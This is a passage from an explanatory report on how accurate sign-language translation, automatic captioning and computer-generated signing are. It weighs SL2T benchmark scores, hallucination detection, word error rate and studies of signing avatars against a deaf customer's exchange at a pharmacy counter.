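The annotator also made real mistakes. In one clip, an interpreter held the sign for 6 at an angle that made it look like a 2, and the annotator wrote "2,500" instead of "6,500". The annotator also turned "Prime Minister John Howard" into "the priest John Howard". In another clip, the annotator wrote that American troops were going to Syria when they were leaving, then corrected this after seeing the whole article. A reversal like that would be a critical error at a pharmacy counter. Yet over all 40 items, the BLEU score for whole articles was only half a point higher than for single sentences.

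### What SL2T's 70 shows

| Translator | What it translated | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | The annotator's 40 sentences, as video at one frame per second | 0.2 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | The same 40 sentences, at the same frame rate | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| Tanzer's model, after extra training on the same five signers | Test sentences it had not trained on | 6.3 | 42.2 |
| Deaf annotator | 40 sentences, with replay and slow motion | 13.0 | 64.6 |
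| SL2T (2026) | The test split from which the annotator's 40 sentences came, without training on FLEURS-ASL | not given | 70 |

A system can score well above zero on BLEURT without understanding the signing. Tanzer found that general-purpose models had virtually no understanding of ASL. For a sentence about new technologies that reveal the structure of the brain, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced "You must think! Use your brain!", probably because the ASL sign involves pointing to the head. GPT-4o did no better, yet it scored 32 for output that had almost nothing to do with the signing. A score of 70 is therefore much closer to the human result than to failure, but it is not a percentage.

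Google DeepMind reports its score on "sd-test", the signer-dependent test split, and Tanzer drew the annotator's sentences from the same split. "Signer-dependent" means that developers may train on other recordings of the five people who appear in the test. SL2T did not use this advantage, since it was tested "zero-shot", without any training on the benchmark.

The conditions match less well. The annotator translated 40 sentences, while SL2T was scored on the whole split. Tanzer warns that the human figure is "not perfectly comparable" with model scores, because the sample is small and may not be representative. If the scores of single sentences had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 40 would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and SL2T's lead of 5.4 points would be a little more than twice that. The lead would probably be real, but its size would be quite uncertain.

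The annotator could replay a clip, and Google DeepMind doesn't say in its announcement whether SL2T translated the test sentences live or after seeing each whole clip. It also doesn't name the version of BLEURT. Tanzer is also on SL2T's core team, so the scoring probably follows the benchmark's recommendations, but the overlap is a reason to want an independent test.

The biggest difficulty is that the references are the original English sentences, not descriptions of what the interpreters signed. When the two differ, a faithful translation of the signing loses points. For example, Tanzer told the interpreters to point instead of spelling out "he", as if everyone already knew the person's gender. One reference says that "he" worked on several television shows in the 1980s. The annotator saw only a pointing sign for the pronoun and wrote "they", a more cautious translation but one further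 from the reference. A model that guesses "he" gets closer to the reference, although it has no more evidence than the annotator.

Style could also account for some of the lead. In the experiment by Yazdani and colleagues, rewording alone raised BLEURT by 0.7 to 5.3 points, and the largest gain is as big as SL2T's lead over the annotator. That experiment used German weather forecasts and much weaker systems, so the numbers do not transfer directly. But SL2T writes smooth English, while some of the annotator's sentences are awkward. One calls tourism in the Sámi region "a cash cow as a form of unification". A measure that gives fluent text higher scores would widen the gap.

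A language model's training data may also have included the English reference sentences, even if it didn't include the videos, because the sentences come from Wikipedia, are public and are widely used by developers. The five sample outputs that Google DeepMind published show no sign of this. They reword the originals freely, whereas a model that had memorized the text would probably reproduce it.

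Even with these reservations, the result is a large advance. Tanzer's model scored 42.2 in 2024 with extra training on the test's own signers, and SL2T scored 70 without any. On carefully prepared ASL in good light, SL2T's English is about as close to the original as a fluent signer's translation. That does not make it better than an interpreter, because the fluent signer was a single annotator with a background in teaching, who translated isolated sentences about unfamiliar subjects and had nobody to ask when a sign was unclear.

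### How the tests differ from a conversation

The sentences in FLEURS-ASL are long and formal. Half take more than 13 seconds to sign, compared with 5.3 seconds in How2Sign. They were translated from English and are mostly in the third person, with no dialogue and few topics from Deaf life, so they probably differ from what people sign spontaneously. The interpreters also had to keep the sentences in their original order, which ruled out some of the ways ASL organizes longer passages. A customer at a pharmacy counter will sign about herself, often in fragments that make sense only as an answer to the last question. Tanzer argues that even human signers often can't understand short clips from How2Sign without the surrounding video, so a model that does well on 13-second sentences may have trouble with a three-sign reply.

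The recordings are also cleaner than video from a phone in a shop. All five interpreters worked in professional recording spaces with plain backgrounds and had both hands free. One signs mainly with the left hand but contributed only 145 of the 1,749 sentences. Tanzer adds that the group covers a limited range of ages and skin tones. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no separate score for one-handed signing, so the score of 70 doesn't show how well the feature works for a customer who is holding the phone herself.

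Fingerspelling needs its own test because an average over whole sentences can hide mistakes in it. *SignGPT* (2026), which describes a two-way translation system, notes that separate evaluations have exposed weaknesses in fingerspelling that overall scores obscure. If a translation's only error is one wrong letter in a drug name, BLEU barely changes, and BLEURT may not change much either.

Georg, Tanzer and colleagues (2024) built FSboard, a fingerspelling dataset, by recording 147 Deaf signers with the selfie camera of a Pixel 4A phone in a variety of places. The supplement to *FSboard* (2025) lists the prompts, which were short phrases, people's names, addresses, web addresses and phone numbers. The dataset contains 3.2 million characters in 266 hours of video. It is closer to real phone use than FLEURS-ASL because it uses an ordinary phone camera and has far more signers. But the signers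 were entering text they had just read, one item at a time. In conversation, signers move in and out of fingerspelling within a sentence, so a program first has to recognize that a word is being spelled. Georg and colleagues call fingerspelling recognition "an incomplete solution" that covers only a small part of translation.

For names and numbers, the useful figure is the exact-match rate, the share of items that are entirely right. A pharmacist can't call a customer back if even one digit of the phone number is wrong. The exact-match rate can be much lower than the share of correct characters. If a program gets 98% of characters right, and its errors are independent of each other, it will get a ten-digit phone number entirely right only about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of 10).

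Scores from different tests can't be compared directly. A person scored about 19.8 BLEU and 56.6 BLEURT on a sample of How2Sign, and 13.0 and 64.6 on FLEURS-ASL, so How2Sign is the easier test for a human translator by BLEU but the harder one by BLEURT. *Toward Real-Time Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (Doan, 2026) describes a system for live use, with a small Raspberry Pi computer as the camera and display, and reports 15.9 BLEU and 44.7 BLEURT on How2Sign. Those scores are about four BLEU points and twelve BLEURT points below the human scores on How2Sign. The system's BLEU score is higher than the human score on FLEURS-ASL, but that doesn't show that it translates better than a person, because the tests are different.

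Most of these tests also give the program the start and end of every sentence. *From Clips to Streams* (2026) proposes a shared test for continuous signing, in which a program has to locate each sentence as well as translate it. It uses two collections of long recordings, How2Sign and the British collection BOBSL, and two artificial ones made by joining separate clips from Chinese and German test sets. This is closer to what a phone has to do at the counter, but the material is still broadcasts, lessons and prepared sentences, in which nobody answers the signer.

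## Which errors do sign-to-text systems make, and who can notice them?

When Google DeepMind announced SL2T, it published five of the model's translations beside the original English and listed the mistakes in them. One original describes a feathered bird of prey that supposedly walked upright on two legs and had claws like a Velociraptor's. In SL2T's translation, the creature "eats grey" and walks on two legs like a velociraptor. Someone who knows no ASL will notice that "eats grey" is a mistake, because it makes no sense. But they can't tell from the translation that it omits the claws and compares the creature's walk, rather than its claws, to a velociraptor's.

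### Where the errors come from

Google DeepMind attributes the mistranslation of "prey" as "grey" to rapid fingerspelling. At a pharmacy, a similar error can turn one drug name into another. Celebrex, a painkiller, and Celexa, an antidepressant, share their first four letters, and a customer who spells quickly may sign the rest unclearly. The pharmacist would then see a correctly spelled name for the wrong drug.

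Google DeepMind also lists rare signs as a weakness. If a sign was rare in the training videos, a program is likely to translate it as a more common sign that looks similar, or as a word that fits the rest of the sentence. Name signs, which Deaf communities give to people so that nobody has to spell their names, are an extreme case. More training videos help little, because the same name sign can belong to different people in different towns. If the customer uses one for her doctor, the program may translate it as an ordinary word. An interpreter who didn't know the sign could get her to repeat the name, as the one in Metzger's pediatric transcript did.

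Signing also varies by region and community. Now Toronto's *‘This is what AI should be used for’* summarizes an impact report that Google wrote with its advisory committee of Deaf organizations and experts. According to the article, Google's model is weak on some regional variation, grammatical details, facial expressions, rare signs and fast fingerspelling.

Black ASL is a variety that developed in the segregated schools for deaf African Americans in the US South. It has its own signs, some borrowed from African American English, such as TRIPPIN'. Its signers mouth fewer English words than white signers do, use a larger signing space and tend to repeat a sign within a sentence. Any of these features could cause errors in a program trained mostly on other signers. Wide signing can take the hands out of a phone camera's picture, and the program may translate a repeated sign as a repeated word.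 Google DeepMind says it trained SL2T on diverse dialects, but its announcement gives no separate score for any of them. In a discussion on the website of Gallaudet University, a university for deaf students, Miako Villanueva asks whether the data behind such systems includes everyday signing and the full diversity of deaf communities.

Some errors involve grammatical features that English and ASL express differently. One of the five originals says that rugby games "kicked off" at ten in the morning, which SL2T translated as "start". Google DeepMind attributes this to a lack of context. An ASL signer can set the time once and leave it unmarked afterwards, so a sentence on its own may mean either "I took aspirin" or "I take aspirin". The company also lists passive constructions as a source of errors, and it classes the missing claws as a failure to translate a classifier. If the customer uses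 her hands to show a rash spreading from her wrist to her elbow, the English might say only that she has a rash.

Losing a negation is more dangerous. Suppose the customer signs "I take aspirin" while shaking her head to mean that she doesn't, and the program misses the headshake. The pharmacist then reads "I take aspirin". None of the errors Google DeepMind published is of this kind, but it published only five sentences, and the weakness with facial expressions suggests that small head movements may cause trouble too.

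Other errors come from the camera image. A few weeks before the launch, Android Authority's *Gboard could soon be able to understand sign language* (2026) reported a warning in the app's code: "Poor lighting. Try moving to a brighter spot." A tracker loses fingers more easily in dim light. If a friend beside the customer gestures while she signs, the tracker may also pick up the friend's hands, and the pharmacist would read the result as the customer's words.

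Finally, a program may produce text when nobody is signing. Ren and colleagues mention dancing as one movement that can occur during a pause in signing. Google DeepMind says it worked on preventing this error in SL2T but doesn't report how often it still happens.

### How a program writes something nobody signed

Hallucination can also happen during real signing. In *Grounding or Guessing?*, Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) explain how it arises and try to detect it.

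A sign-to-text program writes one word or part of a word at a time, using both the video and the words it has already written to estimate how likely each possible next one is. After training on large amounts of text, it will rate "pressure" or "thinners" as likely after "blood", even with no video. This helps with small grammatical words such as "the", which often have no sign of their own, but it causes errors with names, numbers and drugs, which nobody can work out from the rest of the sentence. When the signing is unclear or the picture is poor, the words already written have more influence on the next one, and the result still reads well.

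Older systems, which worked through glosses, had small vocabularies and mostly left things out. According to Hamidullah and colleagues, newer programs built on large language models more often add things.

The researchers forced two programs, SpaMo and TwoStream-SLT, to begin their translations with a phrase unrelated to the video, which showed how strongly earlier words can affect the rest. SpaMo works without glosses, while TwoStream-SLT was trained with them. In one German forecast, rain and snow in the Alps were going to ease during the night. When SpaMo had to begin with "During the day", its translation said they would ease during the day. SpaMo's translation fit the planted phrase in eight of nine published examples, compared with two of nine for TwoStream-SLT. The researchers chose the examples, so these are not error rates. In live translation, the first words often appear before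 the signer has finished. A method such as ReSCUE's also favors words it has already shown, so a wrong opening could distort the rest of a sentence in much the same way.

To detect guessing, Hamidullah and colleagues run the decoder three times: with the real video, with no video, and with the video of a different sentence. They then compare the probabilities of each word *w* in the translation:

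margin(*w*) = ln *P*(*w* with the real video) − ln max[*P*(*w* with no video), *P*(*w* with the wrong video)]

A large margin means the real video made the word much more likely. The formula takes the higher of the two substitute probabilities, so a word counts as a guess if either substitute can explain it. In this invented example, the program has written "I stopped taking blood thinners".

| Word | Probability with the real video | With no video | With the wrong video | Margin |
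|---|---|---|---|---|
| stopped | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| thinners | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The program got the word "stopped" from the signing. It would have written "thinners" almost regardless of what the customer signed, because that word so often follows "blood". "Thinners" may still be correct, since a low margin shows only that the program could have written the word without the video.

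The full method adds other signals, including how far the decoder's internal state shifts when the video is removed. A formula with learned weights combines them into a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each token, with the margin weighted most heavily. To score a whole sentence, the researchers mainly average the lowest-scoring tenth of its tokens, since one invented word can spoil an otherwise sound sentence.

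At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hamidullah and colleagues presented a method that scores translations and flags those with low scores. In one example, the correct translation was "I think the same about you", but the program wrote "I am hoping you are the same". The words "I", "you" and "same" score about 0.9, while "hoping", which the program invented, scores about 0.25. But "am", "are" and "the", which are there only to make the English grammatical, score just as low. The whole sentence scores 0.24, low enough for the method to flag it.

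### How well the detection works

The researchers tested the method on the German weather forecasts and on CSL-Daily, the Chinese sentences about everyday life. They counted a translation as hallucinated if it contained even one content word, such as a noun or verb, that was not in the reference text. This rule also counts many good paraphrases as hallucinations.

Their best-known figure is an accuracy of 97% for SpaMo on the Chinese sentences, but it is weak evidence that their method works, because nearly every translation in that set seems to have counted as hallucinated. One simple signal ranked TwoStream-SLT's Chinese translations only slightly better than chance, yet its average precision was 0.98. The average precision of a random ranking roughly equals the share of sentences that are hallucinated, so that share must have been close to 0.98 too. A detector that flagged every sentence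 would therefore be right almost as often as the researchers' method.

A better measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated sentence gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table compares the video-based score with the decoder's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its output.

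| Program and test set | Video-based score | Plain confidence | Video-based score combined with confidence and two similar text measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaMo (no glosses), German | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.940 |
| SpaMo (no glosses), Chinese | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| TwoStream-SLT (glosses), German | 0.827 | 0.618 | 0.899 |
| TwoStream-SLT (glosses), Chinese | 0.803 | 0.647 | 0.865 |

Checking the video helps a lot with TwoStream-SLT, whose own confidence is a poor guide to its errors. With SpaMo, the model's own confidence ranks sentences just as well, and combining all the signals adds only about 0.01. Like SpaMo, SL2T works without glosses. If it behaves like SpaMo here too, a phone could give a useful warning from the probabilities the model already computes, without the two extra runs. The Chinese figures are uncertain because so few sentences in that set counted as clean.

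The video-based score does not reliably show when the video is poor. When the researchers added increasing noise to the video data for the Chinese sentences, BLEU fell from 17.8 to 7.5, and the share of content words that were not in the reference rose from 53% to 66%. The average reliability score fell only from 0.41 to 0.36, and not steadily. Hamidullah and colleagues describe the score as a way to rank sentences by risk, which is different from the probability that a sentence is wrong.

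The method also cannot detect omissions, because it scores only the words the program wrote. If the program misses the customer's headshake and writes "I take aspirin", both "take" and "aspirin" depend on the video and should score well. A misread sign can score well for the same reason. If SL2T wrote "grey" because it mistook the signer's P for a G, the wrong word still came from the video.

Hamidullah and colleagues conclude that training without glosses causes more hallucination because it weakens a program's use of the video. When they removed the video, SpaMo's internal state changed by 0.20 to 0.35 on their scale, compared with 0.55 to 0.70 for TwoStream-SLT. But they compared only two programs, which also use different language models and split words differently. Their formal proof assumes that programs trained without glosses rely less on the video, so only the measurements can support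 that claim. SL2T was trained on far more signing than either program, which should make it rely less on guessing.

### What each person can see

The pharmacist can judge the English only by whether it makes sense. In one German forecast, the wind was blowing from the southeast. SpaMo's translation had it blowing from the north to northeast, and TwoStream-SLT's left out the direction. Both translations read like ordinary forecasts, so a reader who had not seen the signing would have no reason to question either.

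The customer knows what she signed, so she is the only person at the counter who can compare it with the translation. She has to check it in written English, and even a confident reader may miss a wrong tense or a missing "not" in a line that is still changing. She also has to look at the text while she signs, although signers use gaze as part of the grammar and normally watch the person they are addressing. The folding phone's cover screen also shows the text (Gangwar, 2026, *The Pixel 11 Pro Fold can turn sign language into text*), so the pharmacist may have read a mistake before the customer has had time to find it.

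| Error | Pharmacist | Customer | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word that makes no sense, such as "eats grey" | Likely to notice | Likely to notice if she reads the text | Would ask her to spell the word again |
| Celexa in place of Celebrex | May notice if it conflicts with the customer's records | Has to check the spelling | Can ask her to spell it again |
| A missing "not" | Cannot tell from the text | Has to read the whole sentence closely | Can see the headshake, and can check if unsure |
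| A missing sentence | May notice if a question seems to have gone unanswered | Has to remember everything she signed and compare | Often knows that she has missed something |
| Text when nobody signed | May take it for an answer | Has to be looking at the screen | Sees that the customer is not signing |

A missing sentence is especially hard to catch. Suppose a customer signs to a pharmacist that she takes a blood pressure drug, that it makes her dizzy, and that she wants to keep taking it. If the system drops the sentence about dizziness, the other two still make sense together, so the pharmacist has no reason to suspect an omission. The customer may miss it too, because the two sentences she sees when she glances at the screen are correct.

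The pharmacist can't check a human interpreter's English against the signing either, and interpreters make mistakes that nobody notices. But interpreters usually know when they are unsure and can stop the conversation to ask. They also know what the conversation is about. Such context let the fluent signer in Tanzer's test correct the sentence about troops in Syria, but a system that translates one sentence at a time doesn't have it.

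Fluent English can hide errors even from a judge that has the correct text to compare against. In experiments by Yazdani and colleagues, a language model gave a high score to a translation containing invented winter weather. The model's scores don't show how people would react, but a pharmacist reading a translation would have no correct text to check it against.

Descriptions of the tool may add to users' trust in it. Schenck told readers of a technology site that they could "rest easy" because their phone was ready to be an "on-demand ASL interpreter", but Google recommends the feature only for low-stakes communication. Someone who has read only Schenck's description has little reason to question a translated sentence that looks complete.

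### Ways to catch an error

The simplest safeguard is to let the signer see the text before anyone else does. Now Toronto reports that Gboard users can switch between signing and typing to review or correct a message before they send it. This suits texts and web searches, where a few extra seconds don't matter. But the signer has to find and correct errors in English, so this check is least useful to the people who benefit most from signing instead of typing. In a face-to-face conversation, it would work only if the text stayed hidden from the other person until the signer approved each sentence, which would make both people wait.

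Confidence marks, such as a color behind doubtful words, could help the pharmacist, who needs no ASL to understand them. The results from Hamidullah and colleagues suggest that a program can rank its sentences by risk quite well, but turning that ranking into a useful mark is harder. In the "I am hoping" example, marking every low-scoring word would highlight "am", "are" and "the" along with "hoping". If most sentences carried a mark, the pharmacist would soon ignore them all. A good mark would have to single out critical errors, but the researchers' rule treats a changed drug name and a harmless synonym alike. Even a mark that did this could miss a sentence that had lost its "not".

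Back-translation would let the customer check the meaning in her own language. A second program would turn the English into generated signing, which she would compare with what she had signed. If the first program had lost her headshake, she would see a figure sign that she takes aspirin, and she could correct the error before the pharmacist acted on it. However, the second program also makes errors, and it may raise a false alarm by signing a correct sentence badly. She might also approve a sentence that the pharmacist misunderstands. If she means her most recent pill and the English says "I took my last pill yesterday", the generated signing might show the meaning she intended, while the pharmacist may think she has run out.

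Asking the customer to repeat herself works when the cause of the error was temporary, such as the tracker losing her hand for a moment. It doesn't work when the program has never learned her sign, because the same sign will probably produce the same wrong word, and the repeated word may look like confirmation. She would do better to use a different sign, spell the word slowly or type it. Typing is the safest choice for drug names and doses, since she can compare what she typed with the label on the bottle.

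The pharmacist can also restate the important point in a full sentence, such as "So you do not take any blood thinners now", and wait for an answer that is more than a nod. If the system dropped a "not", the customer can see what the pharmacist now believes and object. This needs no new software, but the captions have to get the pharmacist's sentence right. Restating will not recover something the pharmacist never knew about, such as the dizziness in the missing sentence, unless the pharmacist also asks whether there was anything else.

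## How reliable are automatic captions and computer-generated signing?

When a pharmacist repeats a dose as a check, a deaf customer relying on captions reads the repeated dose there too, so a captioning mistake can make the check fail. A program that generates signing has to recognize the pharmacist's words, as captioning software does, and then translate them into another language.

### Word error rate

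Developers usually report the accuracy of captions as a word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the caption with an exact transcript, finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other, and divides it by the number of words spoken:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of substitutions (wrong words), *D* the number of deletions (missing words), *I* the number of insertions (added words), and *N* the number of words the speaker said. People often restate a WER of 5% as "95% accuracy", but WER can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

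Suppose the pharmacist says, "So, um, take fifteen milligrams twice a day, okay, with food." That is 11 words.

| Caption | Errors | WER | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| So, um, take fifty milligrams twice a day, okay, with food | 1 substitution | 9% | Takes more than three times the dose |
| So, um, take fifteen milligrams twice a day, okay, with the food | 1 insertion | 9% | None |
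| Take fifteen milligrams twice a day with food | 3 deletions | 27% | None, and the text is easier to read |

The dangerous caption has the same WER as a harmless one, and the best of the three captions has the worst WER. If "fifty" were the only mistake in a consultation of 1,000 words, the WER would be 0.1%, and the customer would still take the wrong dose.

Speech recognition, like sign-to-text, is weak on numbers and names because the rest of the sentence often doesn't show which one was meant. "Fifteen" and "fifty," for example, fit the same sentences and differ mainly in their stress and endings, which background noise can easily cover. A clinic would therefore learn more from a separate error rate for numbers and names than from the overall word error rate (WER).

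Punctuation can matter too, but scoring programs usually remove it before counting errors. If the customer asks whether to take ibuprofen and the pharmacist answers "No, aspirin", a caption that reads "No aspirin" has a WER of zero.

Even a 5% word error rate means seven or eight errors a minute at 150 words a minute, a common pace for conversation. If the errors fell at random, about 40% of ten-word sentences would contain at least one. In practice, errors tend to cluster where the sound is bad, so fewer sentences contain errors, but those sentences may be unreadable.

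### Noise, accents and several speakers

A word error rate (WER) is measured on a particular set of recordings. A figure from one person speaking into a good microphone does not predict how accurate captions will be at a pharmacy counter, where the phone lies between two people with a queue nearby.

Background noise tends to make automatic captions miss short, quiet words, and "not" is often one of them. An unfamiliar accent can make the software get a word wrong the same way every time, so asking the speaker to repeat the sentence may not help. When two people talk at once, the software may drop one of them or run their words together. It may replace a rare technical term with a common word that sounds similar, and a sign-to-text program may replace a rare sign with a more common one.

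Google built its captioning app, Live Transcribe, with some of these problems in mind. Savla (2019), in *Real-time Continuous Transcription with Live Transcribe*, explained that a deaf user may not know how noisy a room is. The app shows one circle for the background noise and another for the speaker's voice, so the user can see whether to move the phone closer. Google still listed speaker separation as a possible improvement. Without it, the customer can't tell whether a line came from the pharmacist or the next person in the queue.

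Savla gave no error rate for the app, and speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, but one result in the announcement is still useful. Google had tried coloring the text by confidence, either phrase by phrase or word by word, with yellow for high, green for medium and blue for low. It left the colors out because its research with users found that they distracted people and did not help the conversation. This counts against marking doubtful words in sign-to-text, although a pharmacist reading one short answer may cope with a mark better than someone reading captions for an hour.

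### Automatic captions and CART

In 2019, according to Savla, deaf and hard of hearing people still relied mainly on human captioners, such as CART providers in the United States and palantypists in Britain. These services could be prohibitively expensive and often had to be booked far in advance. Both problems limit the availability of human captioners, but they don't show that automatic captions are as accurate.

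A CART captioner can get a list of names and technical terms before an appointment. During it, the captioner can label speakers, type that a passage was inaudible, or ask someone to repeat a number. Automatic captions usually show the software's best guess without marking it as a guess. But captioners also mishear words, fall behind fast speakers, and make more mistakes on subjects they have not prepared for.

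WER can make a human captioner look less accurate than software that makes a more serious mistake. A person who leaves out "um" and "okay" to keep up with the speaker produces something like the third caption in the table, which has a WER of 27%, while software that transcribes every "um" but gets the dose wrong has a WER of 9%. To compare them fairly, a tester would have to caption the same speech both ways and count critical errors separately from harmless ones.

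The better choice also depends on how much notice there is. People rarely book a captioner to pick up a prescription, but a hospital that schedules a consultation two weeks ahead has time to book one.

### What captions leave out

Even a caption that gets every word right usually omits tone, so a joke can read like an instruction, and it may not show that a phone is ringing or that a pharmacist hesitated before saying "probably". Savla warned that relying only on a transcript can lead to miscommunication, and reported that adding signals such as speech detection and a loudness display made a meaningful difference to users.

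Reading captions also takes the customer's eyes off the pharmacist. If the pharmacist says "take this one in the morning" while pointing at a box, a hearing customer can look at the box while listening, but a deaf customer is reading, and by the time she looks up the pharmacist may be pointing at something else.

Even accurate captions can be hard to follow for signers who read English with difficulty. "Take on an empty stomach" can appear with a word error rate (WER) of zero and still leave the reader unsure whether to eat first. Live captions also move at the speaker's pace, which leaves little time to reread a sentence. Simpler wording might help, but WER would count every changed word as an error.

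### From English text to a signing figure

Computer-generated signing lets viewers follow without reading English, but in a live conversation the program works from text produced by speech recognition. If that text wrongly has "fifty", the program will still clearly sign FIFTY.

One way to produce the signing is to join recordings of single signs. Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-driven Sign Language Generation with Non-manual Markers*, describe a prototype that Apple built with university researchers, including two from Gallaudet. For "Do you commute to work by bike?", it works as follows:

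- The language model GPT-4o translates the sentence into glosses: a point at the other person, then TEND, COMMUTE, WORK, BICYCLE. It may use only signs from a list of 3,915 glosses, and its instructions include well over a thousand example translations. GPT-4o also answers four questions about the English: whether it is a yes/no question, whether it is a question with a word such as "who" or "where", whether it contains a condition, and whether it contains a negation.
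- A second program looks up each gloss in a collection of 12,681 recorded signs, stored as the positions of points on the body, face and hands. If it has several recordings of a sign, it picks the one that starts closest to where the previous sign ended. It blends the recordings together and then moves the eyebrows to fit the type of question.
- An image network draws a realistic person in each of the resulting poses. The researchers trained it on about 40 minutes of How2Sign video, and they shaded each finger differently in the drawings it works from so that it could tell the fingers apart.

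Each step limits what the figure can express. Two recordings of BIG may mean "fairly big" and "very big", but the program chooses between them by how far the hands have to move. The researchers removed classifiers from their data because there were too few examples, so the figure could not use one to show how to hold an inhaler. The program also translates each sentence separately. If the pharmacist mentions two drugs and then says "don't take them together", a human signer can point to the point in space she assigned to each drug, but the figure has no record of those points. DiscoSign (September 2026), a later project that Apple lists beside the study by Zhang and colleagues, aims among other things to keep track of who or what each point in space refers to.

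SignGPT, the two-way system whose developers warned about fingerspelling, needs neither glosses nor a collection of recorded signs. Its developers compressed recorded signing into numbered movement codes, with 128 for the body and face together and 256 for each hand. Each code covers four video frames. Given English text, a language model repeatedly predicts the next three codes, one for the body and face and one for each hand, until the sentence ends. A decoder then turns the codes into the movement of a 3D figure. This can produce smoother signing than joined recordings, but there is no list of glosses to check when a sign is wrong.

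### Why the face is the hard part

Signers use their hands and face at the same time to convey different things. In the bicycle sentence, the signer has to mark the question by raising the eyebrows at the right sign, keeping them up across several others and lowering them at the right moment. A recording of a single sign includes whatever expression the signer had at the time, so joining ten recordings gives ten unrelated expressions.

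Some earlier systems matched a facial expression to each gloss. This makes the avatar look more natural but doesn't convey grammar, because facial grammar extends over whole phrases and the same eyebrow movements can also show surprise or doubt. Video of faces also raises legal questions. Oncins (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Driven Sign Language Interpreting Avatars* that facial expression, gaze and body movement are biometric data, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk in many uses.

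Apple's prototype handled only a small part of this. GPT-4o was good at finding the grammar in the English. Averaged over the four questions, 91% of the features it reported were present, and it found 97% of those that were. It did worst on negation, where about a fifth of its reports were false positives, mostly on sentences with a negative mood, such as "Why do you hate video games?" But the program then adjusted only the eyebrows, and only to separate the two kinds of question from everything else. It did not raise the eyebrows for an "if" or add a headshake for a negation, so only the signs themselves could convey "do not".

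### Apple's test with 30 signers

Zhang and colleagues recruited 30 deaf and hard of hearing adults whose main language was ASL and screened them with a short comprehension test. Most had learned ASL before the age of ten. The participants took a 45- to 60-minute online survey.

One part tested how the figure looked and moved. Participants rated 60.0% of the videos as easy or very easy to understand when the image network redrew a real signer's movements, but only 21.1% when the movements came from joined recordings. Both sets of videos used the same network, so most of the drop probably came from joining the signs, although the glosses behind those videos were also imperfect. Participants complained about blur and cut-off fingers. Fingerspelled letters also jumped about or came too slowly, which matters for drug names.

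The other part tested the translation. Each participant watched 21 videos and wrote down in English what each one meant. They saw the intended sentence only after writing their answer, and then rated the signing against it. Three of the researchers, one of them a fluent Deaf signer, graded how well the participants' answers matched the original, from 0 (nothing like it) to 4 (the same idea).

| What participants watched | Average grade for their English (0–4) |
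|---|---|
| A person signing | 3.89 |
| The full system | 3.42 |
| The full system without the eyebrow step | 3.55 |
| The same figure, working from human-written glosses | 3.15 |

Participants understood the computer-generated signer better than they liked it. With the full system, they rated the meaning acceptable or better in 53.8% of cases and the facial expressions in 48.5%. Zhang and colleagues report 65.3% for grammar and style in their results, but they contradict this in their discussion, where they write that close to half the ratings were poor or very poor. Either way, the ratings were well below those for the human videos.

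The grades also make grammatical mistakes look small. A participant who wrote down a question as a statement lost one point out of four, but at the pharmacy, "Did you stop taking it?" and "You stopped taking it" call for different responses.

Adding eyebrow movements made no significant difference, but the study was not well suited to finding one. Each participant saw three questions twice, once with the eyebrow movements and once without, and read the correct English after the first viewing, so they already knew the answer the second time.

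The biggest limitation of the result is that 26 of the 30 participants rated their English as excellent (15) or good (11), and everyone had to write answers in English. Signers who struggle with English have the most to gain from generated signing, but the study shows very little about how well they would understand it. The sentences also came without context, which probably made them harder to follow than, for example, a pharmacist's reply to a question the viewer had just asked.

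### SignGPT's ratings

*SignGPT* tested a longer process. Its system took 1,000 questions signed by people in How2Sign, translated each into English, had a small language model write a reply of at most 30 words, and signed the reply. Twelve Deaf ASL users aged 20 to 30 rated the results online without knowing which system had produced them. Each reply was rated by three of them, from 1 to 5 for smoothness and from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it was as an answer.

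SignGPT averaged 4.35 for smoothness and 3.67 for appropriateness, compared with 1.26 and 2.71 for MotionGPT, an older system that the researchers retrained on the same data. Another program translated the replies back into English, and GPT-4o rated 52.2% of SignGPT's and 15.7% of MotionGPT's as relevant to the question. The translation program makes mistakes, so the 52.2% may be too low.

These ratings are weak evidence about comprehension. The raters judged whether a reply suited the question, but they didn't have to write down what it meant. A fluent reply that answered the question wrongly could have scored well. The appropriateness scale also seems to have been lenient, since MotionGPT scored 2.71 on it even though raters found its signing badly broken.

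The gap between SignGPT's two scores is the more useful result. In one example, someone asked whether a color was associated with a pain. The language model wrote a reply about the calmness of blue, but the figure's signing translated back as instructions for picking up a brush. The motion was smooth enough that a viewer might not have suspected an error. The researchers warn that smooth signing may be inaccurate, and say that in medical, legal, educational and emergency settings such systems should complement qualified interpreters, not replace them.

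Other developers have run smaller tests. In *Signs as Tokens* (2024), five professional ASL signers gave a system called SOKE 5.32 out of 10 for how well it conveyed the text, and four signers of Chinese Sign Language gave it 6.45. In *SeRV* (2026), five professional ASL signers watched 20 sequences and chose the best of three signing figures for each. This ranks the systems, but even the best one may be hard to understand. *Human-Centered Editable Speech-to-Sign-Language Generation via Streaming Conformer-Transformer and Resampling Hook* (2025) tested a system with a larger group of 20 deaf or hard of hearing adults and five interpreters. It measured usability, trust, inclusivity, how well users could understand how the system worked, and how much editing the output needed.

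In each of these studies, the people who built the system also designed the test. None of the studies tested a commercial product or a live conversation between two people.

### Products for live use

Companies already sell generated signing for live use. Signapse has a live service called SignStream, and a chat version turns typed messages into signed videos, with 60 seconds of free translation a week. The company lists British train operators, Network Rail, NHS England and American airports among its customers.

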